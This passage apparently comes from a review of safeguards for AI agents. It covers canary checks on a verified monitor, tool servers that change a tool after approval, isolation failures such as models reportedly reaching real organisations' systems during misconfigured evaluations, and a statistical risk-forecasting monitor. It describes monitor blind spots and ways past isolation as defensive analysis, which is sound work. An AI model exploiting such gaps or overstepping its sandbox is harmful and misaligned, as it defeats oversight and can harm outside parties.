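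The cases don't show that an update broke a monitor that had worked before. Liao compared each faulty version only with its repair, and says that none of the 18 cases includes an earlier working version. The eight cases that come closest to showing such a break involve a newly supported kind of input that the existing check didn't cover. The cases also can't be used to estimate how common such faults are, because Liao chose ones that were easy to reproduce. A batch of 55 randomly chosen code changes contained no confirmed cases. A later batch of 300 recent changes contained one, and three others were still under examination.

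The lesson still applies fairly directly to a verified checker, because a theorem about its decisions doesn't cover how information reaches it or how its verdicts are delivered. Liao proposes running canaries as tests whenever the framework changes. Operators could also occasionally send one through the live system and confirm that the checker denies it. This would show whether a monitor that reports nothing is still connected, much as changing an aircraft's speed shows whether a vane still moves.

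### Tools that change after approval

The agent's tools can change too, and some of them run on other people's computers. Many agents connect to such tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard in which the agent's software asks a server for a list of its tools and then calls them by name. Metere (2026) points out in *Attested Tool-Server Admission* that approving a server in effect approves every tool it offers now and every tool it adds later. A malicious server can also give a tool a harmless description at first and change it before the agent calls the tool.

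Metere's company, Enclawed, ships an extension that addresses part of this. The server must present a signed statement of its identity and how sensitive the data it handles may be, and the agent can use only tools on a fixed list. In the company's example, an agent may search a Gmail account and draft messages. If the server adds a tool that deletes all mail, the extension blocks any call to it before anything reaches the network.

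The list controls which tools the agent may call, but an approved tool can change what it does. Metere states that the extension doesn't stop an approved server from misbehaving within its permitted tools, and treats later changes to a tool's description as a separate problem. Tether wouldn't necessarily detect a change in the tool's behavior either. It doesn't trace the computer where the tool takes effect, and its network actions record which file goes to which address, so a request to list messages looks the same as a request to delete them if both go to the same server.

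### When the isolation itself is the false assumption

Tether's threat model excludes escapes from the isolated environment, but isolation can also fail because it was set up incorrectly. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported. The case involved no formal proof, but isolation was an environment assumption, and an action that is harmless in an isolated test can harm someone when the isolation fails.

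A similar mistake in Tether's set-up, such as a route that lets network traffic bypass the proxy, would leave the files unprotected even though all of Tether's theorems would still be true. Operators can partly monitor the assumption that no such route exists by having the test environment try to contact a harmless outside address, before the agent starts and at intervals afterwards. A successful contact shows that the isolation has failed, but an unsuccessful attempt shows only that this one route was closed at the time.

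### Estimating the risk before the forbidden step

Tether blocks a forbidden step only when the agent attempts it. An earlier warning would help when a late refusal would leave a task half done, or when a person needs time to review. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tries to predict violations several steps ahead, using statistics instead of a proof.

Twelve rules assign an agent one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. The level depends on the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. An agent that has accessed sensitive data and then does something irreversible over the network, such as sending an email, is rated violated.

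The prediction uses a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of moving to each level depends only on the current level. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated these probabilities from 285 recorded runs of a language-model agent in a simulated environment.

| From | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Mild | – | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
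| Elevated | – | – | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | – | – | – | 0.93 | 0.07 |

An agent at the mild level has a 13% chance of a violation in the next step. The chance is 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07, or about 24%, within two steps and 46% within five. The monitor uses a separate table for each type of task. At each step, it looks up the chance of a violation in the near future and raises an alarm if that chance exceeds a threshold.

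In this model, every agent that runs forever eventually commits a violation, because in its table the risk level can rise but never fall. Dhodapkar and Pishori rightly add that real agents finish their tasks and stop.

The test covered 72 other runs, of which 38 ended in a violation. The monitor caught 36 of the 38 (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps before the violation, and raised a false alarm on 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of the safe runs. With so few runs, the monitor's 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 83% to 99% for detection and from 5% to 27% for false alarms.

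Besides being small, the test almost certainly includes tasks that also appear in training, because all the runs came from 40 tasks that the agent repeated several times, and the researchers divided the runs by type of task and outcome. The labels are also crude. The classifier records that the agent sent an email after reading sensitive data but doesn't inspect the email, so, as the researchers acknowledge, an agent that carefully removed the private details may still count as a violator.

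My main doubt is whether the monitor adds anything beyond knowing the task type. Violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and in 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the 157 runs on system administration and debugging. Over all 357 runs, a monitor that ignored the agent and raised an alarm at the start of every communication or data-handling task would catch 180 of 186 violations (96.8%) and raise a false alarm on 20 of 171 safe runs (11.7%). That is about as good as the Markov monitor, and the warning comes earlier. Testing whether watching the agent's steps helps would require tasks of a single type in which about half the runs end in a violation.
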